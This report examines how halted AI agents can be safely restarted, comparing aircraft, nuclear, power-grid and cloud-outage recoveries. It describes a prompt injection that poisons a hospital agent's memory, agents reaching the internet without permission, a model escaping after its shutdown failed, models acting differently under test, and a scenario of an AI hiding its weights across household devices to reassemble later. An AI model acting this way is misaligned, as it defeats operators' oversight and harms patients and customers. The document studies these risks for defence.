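Suppose a criminal hides an instruction in a wholesaler's online catalogue. The hospital's supply agent reads it, saves it in its memory as a note about a preferred supplier, and begins ordering gloves from a company that doesn't exist. The hospital halts the agent. Before restarting it, staff have to answer four questions:

- What caused the fault?
- Has someone removed the cause?
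- What did the incident leave behind?
- If the fault returns, who will notice, and how quickly can they stop the agent?

The hospital has to change the agent, not just delete the catalogue entry, because criminals can plant the same text elsewhere. For example, it could stop the agent from adding a supplier without a clerk's approval. Even then, several things could bring the fault back.

| What may remain | How it could bring the fault back | What to do before the restart |
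|---|---|---|
| Altered model weights | Every new copy has the same fault | Compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one recorded at release |
| Agent memory | The agent reads the planted note again | Start with an empty memory, or restore only checked entries |
| Stolen credentials | The criminal signs in without the agent | Cancel them all and issue new ones |
| Scheduled jobs and queued messages | Old orders go out when the service returns | List and cancel them first |
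| Code and tests that the agent wrote | The tests share the agent's mistakes | Have people or an unrelated model review them |

The last row matters most for agents that write software. Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent adds code to a company's codebase and then reads that code as background for its next task. Over months, any bias in the agent's work can spread into the tests that should catch it. They also warn that monitors tuned to one model may work poorly on its replacement. Repairing a model also changes it, so engineers should test the monitors again on the version that will run.

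### Copying the evidence before wiping anything

Wiping a system and reinstalling everything is the quickest way to clean it, but this also destroys the record of what went wrong. Before the wipe, investigators need copies of the activity logs, the agent's memory and instructions, the queues, and the exact model version. OpenAI's early restart in July shows the risk of cleaning up without understanding the incident, because its agents were soon reaching the internet without permission again.

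The hospital also needs the evidence to tell which backup is safe. Suppose the logs show that the planted note entered the agent's memory on 3 March, and the hospital, which makes a backup every night, noticed on 20 March. The backup from 19 March is the most complete, but restoring it would put the note back. The backup from 2 March is clean but lacks more than two weeks of stock records. The hospital could take the agent's software, instructions and memory from the older backup and the stock records from the newer one, after checking the records for planted text.

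Spare parts can carry faults, just as backups can. In October 2018, mechanics replaced a sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia with one that a repair shop had probably calibrated wrongly. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the aircraft repeatedly pushed its nose down on the next flight, until the crew switched off the motor responsible and landed safely. Mechanics then cleaned other instruments and ran a ground test, which gave a satisfactory result. The aircraft crashed the next morning, killing all 189 people on board.

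### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

The nose-down commands came from software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it. Nine days after the crash, the US regulator, the FAA, ordered airlines to adopt a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software, and the aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the European regulator, EASA, grounded it the day after that. The FAA did so on 13 March, after flight data and wreckage suggested a link between the crashes.

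The emergency procedure relied on pilots to recognise the fault and react in time while several other alarms were going off. In its final review, the FAA (2020) required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of this system not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. A hospital would make the same mistake if it restarted its supply agent and relied on a tired clerk to spot the bad orders among 300 a night.

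The FAA listed seven safety issues with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing's new software compares two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It pushes the nose down only once per event, and never further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. EASA's test flights confirmed that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, so "off" is a safe state for this function.

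The reviewers also looked beyond the known cause and found that a very unlikely computer fault or a single wiring failure could have moved the tail in the same dangerous way. Neither had caused the crashes, and a review limited to MCAS would have missed both.

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records the later steps in the aircraft's return to service. Auditors checked in June and September 2020 that Boeing had coded the safety requirements correctly, and test pilots flew the modified aircraft in the week of 29 June. Experts who had no part in the original approval reviewed the changes. The head of the FAA took the new pilot training and flew the aircraft on 30 September, then lifted the grounding order on 18 November, 20 months after the grounding began.

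After the FAA lifted the grounding order, each of the 72 US-registered aircraft still needed new software, altered wiring, a sensor test and an operational readiness flight before returning to service, according to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020). Pilots had to complete the new training, and FAA inspectors reviewed each aircraft built during the grounding in person. An AI restart likewise needs both a general approval and a check of each agent, because a provider can repair a model but can't check the memory and queues of every agent that uses it.

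Most of the 390 aircraft worldwide needed approval from other countries' regulators. According to Wings, EASA set four conditions within days of the grounding: investigators had to understand both accidents sufficiently, EASA had to approve Boeing's changes and make them mandatory, EASA had to finish its own wider design review, and crews had to be adequately trained. Boeing therefore knew early what would end the halt in Europe, whereas Anthropic heard conflicting conditions in June 2026.

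EASA cleared the Boeing 737 Max in January 2021 after its own investigation. In some simulated failures, EASA's pilots got different results from those Boeing had recorded. EASA found no further immediate danger in these cases, but it prohibited one type of high-precision approach and concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's safety assessments went beyond MCAS. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), China's aviation authority was then the only major one that had not approved the aircraft.

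Victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the FAA's review and the agency's allegedly close ties with Boeing, according to FLYING. EASA's separate tests partly address these criticisms. But reviewers can clear only what they examine. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a manufacturing fault unrelated to MCAS.

### What a nuclear plant must show after an automatic shutdown

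When instruments at a nuclear plant detect a dangerous condition, circuit breakers cut the power that holds the control rods up. The rods drop into the reactor and stop the chain reaction. On 25 February 1983, both breakers at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report Generic Letter 83-28, Item 4.5.3*.

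The automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier, but an operator had shut the reactor down by hand and nobody had noticed the failure. The plant then went back into operation with its automatic shutdown broken. The company discovered this only on 26 February, when the regulator's questions led it to reread a computer printout, according to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983).

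Shortly after the second failure, staff lubricated all but one of the failed small attachments that trip the breakers, and could then no longer reproduce the fault. Someone later damaged the remaining attachment before investigators could inspect it.

In July 1983 the regulator wrote to every operating plant. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) asked for programmes to ensure that staff fully understand the cause of an unplanned shutdown, and how the safety equipment responded, before they restart. Companies had 120 days to report under oath how far they complied. The NRC's staff judged the programmes against four restart criteria:

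1. The reviewers have established the root cause and the sequence of events.
2. Someone has corrected the cause.
3. The main safety systems responded within their limits.
4. The review has not uncovered a new safety concern.

If a shutdown fails any of these criteria, an independent group has to assess it before the plant restarts. The third criterion would have kept Salem shut after 22 February. It also applies to AI, because a halt tests whether the means of stopping works. After OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, a review needed to explain that failure as well as how the model had escaped.

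According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, plants needed equipment that records enough data for the review to diagnose a shutdown, and the regulator planned instructions for preserving evidence after an incident. Plants of Salem's type also had to connect the automatic shutdown signal to a second device that opens the breakers. At Salem, only the manual switch had used that device, so the operator could stop the reactor when the automatic system could not.

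### What clean tests can prove

A repaired system that passes every test may still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate is p, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n this is about p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The table applies this bound to a fleet of agents that takes ten million actions a day.

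| Clean actions in testing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the fleet could still have |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Ten misdirected boxes of gloves a day may be acceptable, but ten wrong doses are not. One failure in n test trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so engineers would need almost 60% more trials to support the same claim. If they change the model to fix that failure, they should start the count again from zero.

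At Salem, the manufacturer tested each new device 25 times, and the company tested it ten more times after installation. By the same formula, 35 clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate of about 8%. The regulator also relied on knowing how the devices wear out, which tests alone could not show. Both breakers had worked on 20 February, two days before they failed.

The formula works only if the tests resemble real use. Criminals choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure, so millions of ordinary orders reveal little about how an agent would handle a planted instruction. Somani and colleagues add that models may behave differently when someone is testing them.

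A limited restart gives more realistic evidence. Suppose the old fault occurred once in every 100,000 actions. To be 95% confident that the repair has lowered that rate, engineers need about 300,000 actions without a failure. If returning 1% of the fleet's work to the agents produces 100,000 actions a day, this takes three days, or six if monitoring catches only half of the failures. Engineers should start with reversible actions, because failures during this period affect real customers.

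### Who should have to prove what

In aviation, the manufacturer must show that its design meets the rules, and the regulator checks the evidence. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on signs of a possible link between two crashes, but spent 20 months establishing that the plane could return to service. Requiring more evidence to restart than to stop makes sense when another crash could kill hundreds of people and airlines can fly other aircraft in the meantime.

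For AI, too, the provider should usually bear the burden of showing that a restart is safe. It has the weights, the logs and the engineers, and it gains most from a restart. But its own tests aren't enough, as the differences between EASA's results and Boeing's records show. Because no provider can prove that a model will never fail, officials should have to state what they want shown and how much remaining risk they would accept. European regulators had no such limit for volcanic ash until the 2010 airspace closure forced them to set one.

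The burden of proof should also depend on the incident. After a faulty update, the provider can return to a version with a good record, and officials who want to keep that version off should have to explain why. If criminals or the system itself may be working against the responders, a few days without trouble are weak evidence of safety, and the provider should need an outside review before restarting.

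More proof costs time, and patients and bank customers pay for it. Another round of testing is worthwhile when

reduction in the chance of relapse × harm from a relapse > cost of staying off during the tests

In the earlier invented example, £1 million is lost for every hour that hospitals go without their agents, so another day of tests costs £24 million. If a relapse would do £200 million of harm, the tests must lower the chance of relapse by more than 12 percentage points to be worthwhile. If better monitoring would stop a relapse early and limit the harm to £40 million, the tests would have to lower the chance by more than 60 points, which is unlikely unless a relapse is probable. Hospitals with such monitoring could therefore restart sooner.

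Both industries also separated work that had to precede the restart from work that could follow it. The NRC did this with the Salem repairs. EASA let the 737 MAX fly again before Boeing had finished a study of the cockpit alarms, due within 12 months, because it judged that the open questions posed no immediate danger. Dividing the work this way avoids making every desirable improvement a condition of restart, but someone has to enforce the later deadlines when there is less pressure to meet them.

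### Whether a halt should expire

An order that lapses unless officials renew it, as suggested earlier for the AI Kill Switch Act, can't stay in force through neglect. But renewals can become a formality. If the 737 MAX order had needed renewing every week, officials would have had to sign it nearly 90 times.

Longer intervals would help, perhaps three days for the first renewal, then two weeks, then a month. A system that may be working against its operators should stay off if officials miss a deadline, but one with a tested repair for a faulty update could safely return by default.

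Each renewal of the halt could also cover fewer uses. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) dealt separately with newly certified aircraft, foreign aircraft in US airspace and the existing American fleet. Officials renewing an AI halt could similarly justify keeping it for agents that make payments and lift it for agents that only draft text.

### When nobody finds the cause

Salem's investigators never found a single clear cause to fix. They initially identified six possible contributors, including dirt, wear and poor lubrication, whose effects had probably combined. The regulator still accepted new devices because all six contributors came with age, so a new device would probably work. It also required checks before startup that each breaker opened with no more than 31 ounces of force, since one had needed 38. The company had six months to set a replacement interval,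 and it promised to test a breaker through 2,000 operations.

A deployer can restart an AI system without knowing which fault caused the problem if one measure removes every plausible cause. For example, if all the plausible causes arrived with the March update, returning to the February version removes them. That isn't enough if the plausible causes also include stolen credentials or planted text, which would affect the February version too. The deployer could then bring the agent back only as an adviser, or replace it.

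An agent that may be resisting its operators is harder to clear for restart, because it could be behaving well only while it waits. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the program finds reports that restrictions are easing, it reassembles the system. His surest remedies are to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected computers and networks, and he doubts that anyone would pay for replacement without a near-existential disaster.

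Research on such incidents offers little other help with the restart. Gruetzemacher adds that a good recovery leaves people free to change course later. But he gives no test for whether a threat has gone, and he lists recovery among the parts of his framework that need more work. Somani and colleagues group their recommendations under detection, escalation and containment, with no heading for recovery.

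## How power grids restart after a blackout, and what carries over to AI

A halted system that has met every restart criterion can still fail again if everyone switches it on at once. Grid operators face this problem after a blackout, and they handle it with a procedure called a black start, in which a few power stations that can start without outside electricity bring back the others in stages. Spain and Portugal had to use this procedure after both countries lost all their power on 28 April 2025, and investigators have since documented both the collapse and the recovery.

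### Why nobody can simply switch a dead grid on

Most power stations need electricity to start. A gas or coal station has to run pumps, fans and control systems before it produces anything, and a nuclear plant needs power for cooling even while it is shut down. Starting is slow even when the grid is running. About 15 minutes before the Iberian blackout, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, asked several companies how soon they could connect another conventional power station. The quickest offer was 90 minutes, according to the Spanish government's committee of inquiry.

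Supply also has to match demand from second to second, because a grid stores very little energy. Europe's large generators turn in step, producing current that alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz). When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. At 49 hertz, automatic devices start to disconnect customers, and at about 47.5 hertz, generators disconnect to avoid damage. Connecting a town barely changes the frequency of a continental grid, but it can stall a lone generator.

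Operators also have to control voltage. Voltage rises at the far end of a long line that carries little current, and protective devices disconnect equipment when it gets too high. To energise an empty line, operators therefore need a generator that can counteract the rise and, soon afterwards, customers at the far end to draw power.

### A black start in order

1. **Survey and isolate.** Operators find out what has broken and what is still live. They open the switches between lines, power stations and towns, so that returning power reaches only the places they choose.
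2. **Start a self-starting unit.** This is often a hydroelectric station. CleanTechnica's *From Darkness to Light* (2025) explains that a small battery or diesel engine is enough to open the water gates and energise the generator.
3. **Energise a line to a larger plant.** The small station runs the larger one's pumps and fans until it can supply itself.
4. **Add load in small blocks.** Operators connect one district, wait for the frequency to settle, and connect another.
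5. **Hold frequency and voltage.** One station, the frequency master, adjusts its output after every change while the others hold theirs steady. If two stations both tried to correct the frequency, they could work against each other.
6. **Build islands.** Other teams do the same elsewhere. Each powered area is an island with its own frequency, so one island can collapse without taking down the rest.
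7. **Synchronise the islands.** Before joining two islands, operators match their voltage, their frequency and the timing of their alternating current. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz, the two currents line up only once every ten seconds, and closing the switch at the wrong moment can damage generators. Automatic devices block a bad connection, as one did on the Swiss line that failed before Italy's 2003 blackout.
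8. **Restore customers by priority.** Power stations, nuclear cooling and control centres come first, then places such as hospitals and waterworks, and most homes later.

Operators can't follow the priorities strictly at first. They may have to connect an ordinary suburb before a hospital because the suburb lies on the line they have just energised and they need its demand to hold the voltage down.

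### Why returning demand is larger than normal

Suppose a district has 1,000 refrigerators that each run for 20 minutes of every hour and draw 100 watts while running. Normally about a third of them run at any moment, drawing about 33 kilowatts together. After several hours without power they are all warm, so when power returns they all start at once and draw 100 kilowatts. Heaters and air conditioners behave the same way, and many motors briefly draw several times their normal current as they start. Engineers call this surge cold load pickup.

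A simplified calculation shows what the surge does to a small island. Let P be the demand of a new block in megawatts, E the energy stored in the island's spinning machines in megawatt-seconds, and r the number of megawatts that its turbines can add each second. The frequency keeps falling until the turbines have caught up, and the total fall in hertz is

fall = 50 × P² / (4 × E × r)

A hypothetical hydro island with 200 megawatts of running capacity might have E = 600 and r = 5, which makes the fall P²/240. The table assumes that demand returns at three times its normal level.

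| District's normal demand | Demand on reconnection | Fall in frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MW | 9 MW | 0.3 Hz | The island holds |
| 5 MW | 15 MW | 0.9 Hz | It holds, barely above 49 Hz |
| 10 MW | 30 MW | 3.8 Hz | Generators disconnect before the turbines catch up |

After the last district reconnects, the frequency falls below 49 hertz in less than a second and below 47.5 hertz after about two and a half seconds. The island stays powered only if automatic devices disconnect enough customers again in time. An operator who expected the district to draw its normal 10 megawatts would have predicted a harmless fall of 0.4 hertz.

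Because the fall depends on the square of the block, adding three blocks of 10 megawatts separately is much safer than adding one of 30. Doubling the number of generators in the island doubles both E and r, so operators can safely connect blocks twice as large. A restoration therefore tends to start slowly and speed up. According to Enlit, Red Eléctrica announced at 7:37 pm that about a fifth of demand was back. That first fifth had taken seven hours, and nearly all the rest returned in less than twelve more.

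### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The grid collapsed because the voltage was too high. The voltage began to rise across Spain at 12:32 pm, and wind and solar plants disconnected. Many of them had been helping hold the voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The automatic schemes that cut off customers worked as intended, but they were designed for a shortage of power and couldn't stop the voltage from rising.

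ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators that succeeded UCTE, published its *Expert Panel Final Report* in 2026. The panel's 49 experts, from grid operators and regulators across Europe, found no single root cause. Renewable plants in Spain did not adjust to changes in voltage, many conventional plants gave less support than the rules required, and operators had to manually switch some of the equipment that lowers voltage. About 58% of that equipment was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

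Spain and Portugal lost about 31,500 megawatts of demand, 5,900 of it in Portugal, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). The main steps in restoring power, given in Spanish time, come mostly from the chronology that ENTSO-E (2025) published in May.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal lose all power |
| 12:35 and 12:43 | Portugal's operator asks its two self-starting stations to start |
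| 12:44 | The first line from France is live again |
| 13:04 | The connection with Morocco is live again |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydro stations have begun black starts |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two islands form in Portugal |
| 18:36 | The first line between Spain and Portugal is live again |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
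| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spain's demand is back |

The transmission grid, which carries power over long distances, took almost 12 hours to restore in Portugal and about 15 and a half hours in Spain (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

### Building from inside or drawing on a neighbour

A country can build islands from its own self-starting stations, or it can extend a live neighbour's grid across the border. Starting from the neighbour's grid is much easier because it already holds a steady frequency. Connecting 30 megawatts of demand would collapse the small hydro island but hardly affects a grid that serves most of Europe. However, the neighbour must have escaped the blackout and have power to spare, and the help spreads only as fast as operators can energise lines from the border.

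*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how the two countries restarted their grids. Spain relied mainly on power from France and Morocco, and added black starts (starting stations without outside power). Portugal began with two of its own stations and later drew on Spain. It had little choice, since Spain is its only neighbour by land and was blacked out too. According to PAC World, Portugal's operator called on a hydro station at Castelo do Bode and a gas station at Tapada do Outeiro within ten minutes. The first attempts failed, and more than three and a half hours passed before an island, a section of the grid running on its own, formed. Once the line to Spain was live, Portugal needed less than six more hours to restore its grid.

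Spain's own black starts had mixed results. Attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to restore power there from neighbouring areas, according to Power Magazine. Red Eléctrica (2025), which was also arguing for more interconnections, called the one with France crucial to the recovery, and the timeline supports its claim. France could help only because Europe's grid had disconnected from Spain in time. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists that automatic separation among the things that worked.

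Portugal restored its grid before Spain did, but it had less than a quarter of Spain's demand to restore, so the finishing times don't show which strategy is faster. The failed starts are better evidence, and suggest that operators should begin with both strategies at once because they can't know which stations will start.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario was about twice as large, with 61,800 megawatts of demand lost. An area of western New York around the big hydro stations at Niagara kept its power, and operators in both countries restored the grid outwards from there. Parts of the United States still waited four days for power, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, partly because several of its nuclear reactors took days to restart. A live source lets operators start restoring the grid, but customers still have to wait until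 enough large plants are running again.

### What slowed the return

The expert panel found that voice communications failed at power stations and local grid companies, although the national operators' systems kept working. Operators in a control room could therefore decide on the right next step but be unable to tell the station that had to carry it out. The panel recommends voice and data links that work for at least 24 hours and don't rely on public telephone networks.

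Solar panels also made islands unstable. According to the Spanish government's committee, some of the devices that connect panels to the grid restart by themselves after a disturbance, once the voltage has been steady for typically three to five minutes. Suppose an operator connects a district because a new island needs 10 megawatts of demand. Five minutes later, the district's panels switch on and supply 8 megawatts, leaving the island with only 2 megawatts of that demand. Operators cannot see or control most small installations. The expert panel wants clear rules on when these installations may reconnect, because lines with a lot of solar power can bring down an island if operators energise them too early.

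Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, inspected nine hydro stations and one local grid company. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the CNMC considered the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever fully tested the process. Some stations in the plan weren't available on the day, and operators had to use others. The plans were also out of date, according to Qué!'s *La investigación del apagón de la CNMC* (2026). Spain recovered within a day partly because it had more stations to fall back on than its plan needed.

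The CNMC set the cost of the restoration at €38.7 million, which customers will pay through their bills, according to Público's *La CNMC fija el coste de reposición posapagón en 38,7 millones* (2026). That is less than €1 for each person in Spain.

### The same steps for AI agents

The table applies the procedure to a provider that has repaired a model used by supply agents in 1,000 hospitals.

| Step on a grid | Equivalent for the supply agents |
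|---|---|
| Survey and isolate | List the agents and any copies still running; hold queued messages and scheduled jobs |
| Start a self-starting unit | Bring up a small trusted core that needs no other AI |
| Energise a line to a larger plant | Use the core to check and start the AI that monitors agents |
| Add load in small blocks | Reconnect a few hospitals at a time, with a rule for stopping |
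| Hold frequency and voltage | Watch errors, delays and the queue for human review; put one person in charge of each step |
| Build islands | Keep each group's agents from exchanging work with other groups |
| Synchronise | Compare versions, permissions and records before joining groups |
| Restore by priority | Start with the hospitals that would suffer most from further delay |

The trusted core is what staff need to supervise everything else: a way to sign in, the activity logs, the inventory of agents, a telephone line and fixed rules such as spending limits. Monitoring is the part most likely to contain a circular dependency. If a halt covers the model behind an automated monitor like OpenAI's, engineers need each running to restart the other. They can break the loop by having people and fixed rules supervise the monitor first, and by testing it on recorded incidents before using it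 on live agents.

AI also has something like cold load. After a three-night halt, an agent that normally places 300 orders a night may find 900 waiting, and programs that automatically retry failed requests can add more. The provider should therefore size each restart step by the work that will arrive. Ten hospitals with three nights of orders each will bring as much work as 30 hospitals on a normal night. The provider should also hold back agents that would restart by themselves, just as the panel wants solar systems held back.

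A stop rule specifies in advance when to halt the expansion and what to disconnect. For example, the provider might return the newest group to its fallback if more than one order in 1,000 is wrong, or if flagged orders wait more than an hour for a clerk. The person who applies the rule shouldn't be someone whose sales depend on finishing quickly.

Suppose the provider starts with 10 hospitals and doubles the number every four hours. All 1,000 are running after 28 hours. If deliveries take two days, that is 20 hours before the first wrong order arrives. Waiting two days at each step would solve this, but the restart would take two weeks. It is better to check a sample of orders before they go out. A random sample of 300 will probably reveal a fault that affects one order in 100, but much rarer faults can slip through, so someone still has to check the deliveries when they arrive.

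Before groups reconnect, staff have to compare their records. If the hospitals' accounts list 40 unpaid invoices and the wholesaler's list only 25, agents could pay 15 invoices twice once the groups are connected. Staff also need to read any messages waiting to pass between the groups, because an instruction planted in one group could reach the other as soon as they reconnect. They should also make sure they can separate the groups again.

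An unaffected model can support a restart as a live neighbouring grid does, by filling in for the halted model. Opus 4.8 did this while Fable 5 was off. The provider can keep the substitute running while it gradually moves work back to the restarted model. This only helps if the substitute doesn't share the fault, and models are less interchangeable than French and Spanish electricity. If officials have halted every comparable model, deployers have to start from their own fallbacks, as Portugal had to restart from its own power plants.

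### Where the comparison fails

All generators on a connected grid share one frequency, which shifts when supply and demand drift apart, so every generator gets the same warning. AI systems have no equivalent shared signal. Error rates, complaints and unusual payments come from different organisations at different speeds, and a wrong order can look normal until somebody opens the delivery. A provider that waits for its measurements to settle before the next restart step may therefore miss problems that those measurements don't capture.

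Monitoring one signal isn't enough, even on a grid. ENTSO-E's May chronology describes the Iberian system as within its normal operating range when the incident began, and the defences that relied on frequency couldn't stop a voltage problem. This is a reason to give an AI restart a stop rule that covers several kinds of harm, and to authorise someone to stop the restart on suspicion alone.

Grid equipment can be faulty, but it doesn't act against its operators. A criminal, or an AI system that resists control, can wait to act until all 1,000 hospitals are back, and restarting in smaller steps doesn't prevent this. Keeping the agents' permissions narrow for several months after the last step would at least limit the damage.

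Because AI can be copied, engineers can run an exact copy of the repaired agent on last month's orders before it places a real one, whereas grid operators can only simulate a country's grid. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, so the first group restarted reveals more about the rest than it would with ten hydro stations, which may fail for ten different reasons. But copying also makes a halt harder to complete, because a copy outside the provider's control may keep running. Agents are also harder to isolate. An open switch isolates a power island completely, while two groups of agents that can't message each other may still read the same website or edit the same code.

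Restoring service by priority should be easier with AI than with a power grid. A hospital on a dead grid has to wait until a live line reaches it, but an AI provider can reconnect any customer it can identify, in any order. It doesn't need to reconnect an ordinary office first to keep the system in balance. The exceptions are again hospitals that get access through resellers, because the provider can't identify them.

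## How restarts of computing services have failed

Companies restart large computing services far more often than countries restart power grids, and they often publish an account after a serious outage. Fixing the original fault often takes less time than restoring the service. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but it took ten days for the number of Windows machines online with its software to return to about 99% of the usual level. In October 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, repaired the first fault in under three hours, then spent almost 12 more hours on the failures that followed.

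### Repair tools that need the broken system

Facebook disappeared from the internet for about six hours on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, someone ran a command to check the capacity of the network between the company's data centres, and the command disconnected all of them. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug, according to Facebook (2021).

The failure then spread to Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses of machines. Engineers had programmed each server to withdraw from the internet if it lost contact with the data centres, which makes sense when one location fails. This time every location lost contact at once, so all the DNS servers withdrew and nobody could reach them, even though they still worked.

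Facebook's engineers normally repaired such faults over the network that had just failed, which created a circular dependency. Their separate emergency connection was down too, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security and tamper-resistant equipment slowed them further.

The CrowdStrike outage also made its own repair harder for some customers. To repair a crashed machine, someone had to start it in safe mode and delete the faulty file, which required a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that some organisations couldn't easily get their keys because of the outage.

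A backup may also work when a system stops responding but fail when that system returns wrong data. During the AWS outage, the customer support website switched to another region as planned. It could also skip a check of customers' accounts if the checking system didn't respond, but that system returned invalid data instead, which locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

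In a metastable failure, a service stays overloaded after the trigger has gone because its response to the overload keeps creating more work. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern. The engineer Brooker (2021) recommends the paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, since people in control engineering and health care already knew of similar problems.

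Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. The programs that call it give up after two seconds without a reply, and retry up to three times. A fault then cuts capacity to 400 requests a second. If engineers fix it in three seconds, 1,200 requests are waiting, but all get a reply within two seconds and the queue clears in another six.

If the fix takes ten seconds, callers start to give up and retry. Each original request now leads to four attempts, so the load climbs from 800 to 3,200 requests a second. When full capacity returns, about 13,600 requests are waiting. The service handles them in order of arrival, so a new request waits more than 13 seconds, and its caller gives up before then. The service is running at full speed but processing only abandoned requests, while the queue grows by 2,200 requests a second.

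The overload persists because the service uses its capacity on abandoned requests. If it could skip them, it would answer 1,000 live requests a second, more than the 800 arriving, and would soon recover.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) derives a level of demand below which a service is certain to recover once the trigger has gone:

safe demand = normal capacity / (largest multiplication of load × largest division of capacity)

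In the example, retries multiply the load by four and leave the capacity unchanged, so the safe demand is 1,000 / 4 = 250 requests a second. If the overload also halved the capacity, the safe demand would be 125.

| Retry rule | Load if every request fails | Recovery is certain if demand is below |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three retries | 3,200 | 250 |
| One retry | 1,600 | 500 |
| Retries limited to 10% of new requests | 880 | 909 |
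| No retries | 800 | 1,000 |

Most companies run their services above the safe load because staying below it would leave most of their machines idle. Huang and colleagues describe a database that used only 10–30% of its capacity and recovered by itself from a large disturbance.

During a load test at Twitter, overload reduced the servers' capacity. Long queues filled the servers' memory, and the time spent clearing it slowed them down, which made the queues longer. Engineers cut the load to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the share of successful requests kept falling and recovered only after they restarted the service.

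Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 22, and engineers usually had to turn work away to recover. The researchers searched for this pattern in public reports that were often vague, so their count doesn't show what share of all outages is metastable.

Retries can also slow other organisations' networks, as happened when Facebook was down and billions of devices kept looking up its address. Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, which supports internet infrastructure, reported a 40% rise in stray DNS traffic worldwide, according to Krebs on Security (2021).

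### Twelve hours of aftermath at AWS

The AWS outage began just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, when automated software left an empty DNS record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers had restored the record by 2:25 am.

By then the fault had spread to EC2, which rents out virtual machines. The system that manages EC2's physical servers holds a temporary claim, or lease, on each one and has to check in with it every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for two and a half hours. When DynamoDB recovered, the system tried to renew all the expired leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out. Each failed attempt added more work to the queue.

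AWS had no established procedure for this state, which it calls "congestive collapse". At 4:14 am, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am.

The backlog then moved to the system that connects new virtual machines to the network. Machines started without working connections, and automatic health checks registered the delay as a fault. The checks repeatedly removed healthy equipment from service and put it back, until engineers switched off part of the automatic removal at 9:36 am. EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 pm.

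At both Facebook and AWS, a safeguard designed for local faults removed working equipment during a widespread fault. AWS is now limiting how much capacity its safeguard can remove. An AI restart could fail the same way if a monitor suspends every agent that responds slowly, because nearly all agents may be slow after a halt.

Engineers can estimate in advance how vulnerable a service is. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulations, though it demonstrates the method on a simple example. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) studies which queue sizes and retry rules make a retry storm possible, and how long recovery takes. AWS, which had already tested its systems at large scale, is now adding tests of how the server manager recovers.

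### Updates and removals that spread a fault

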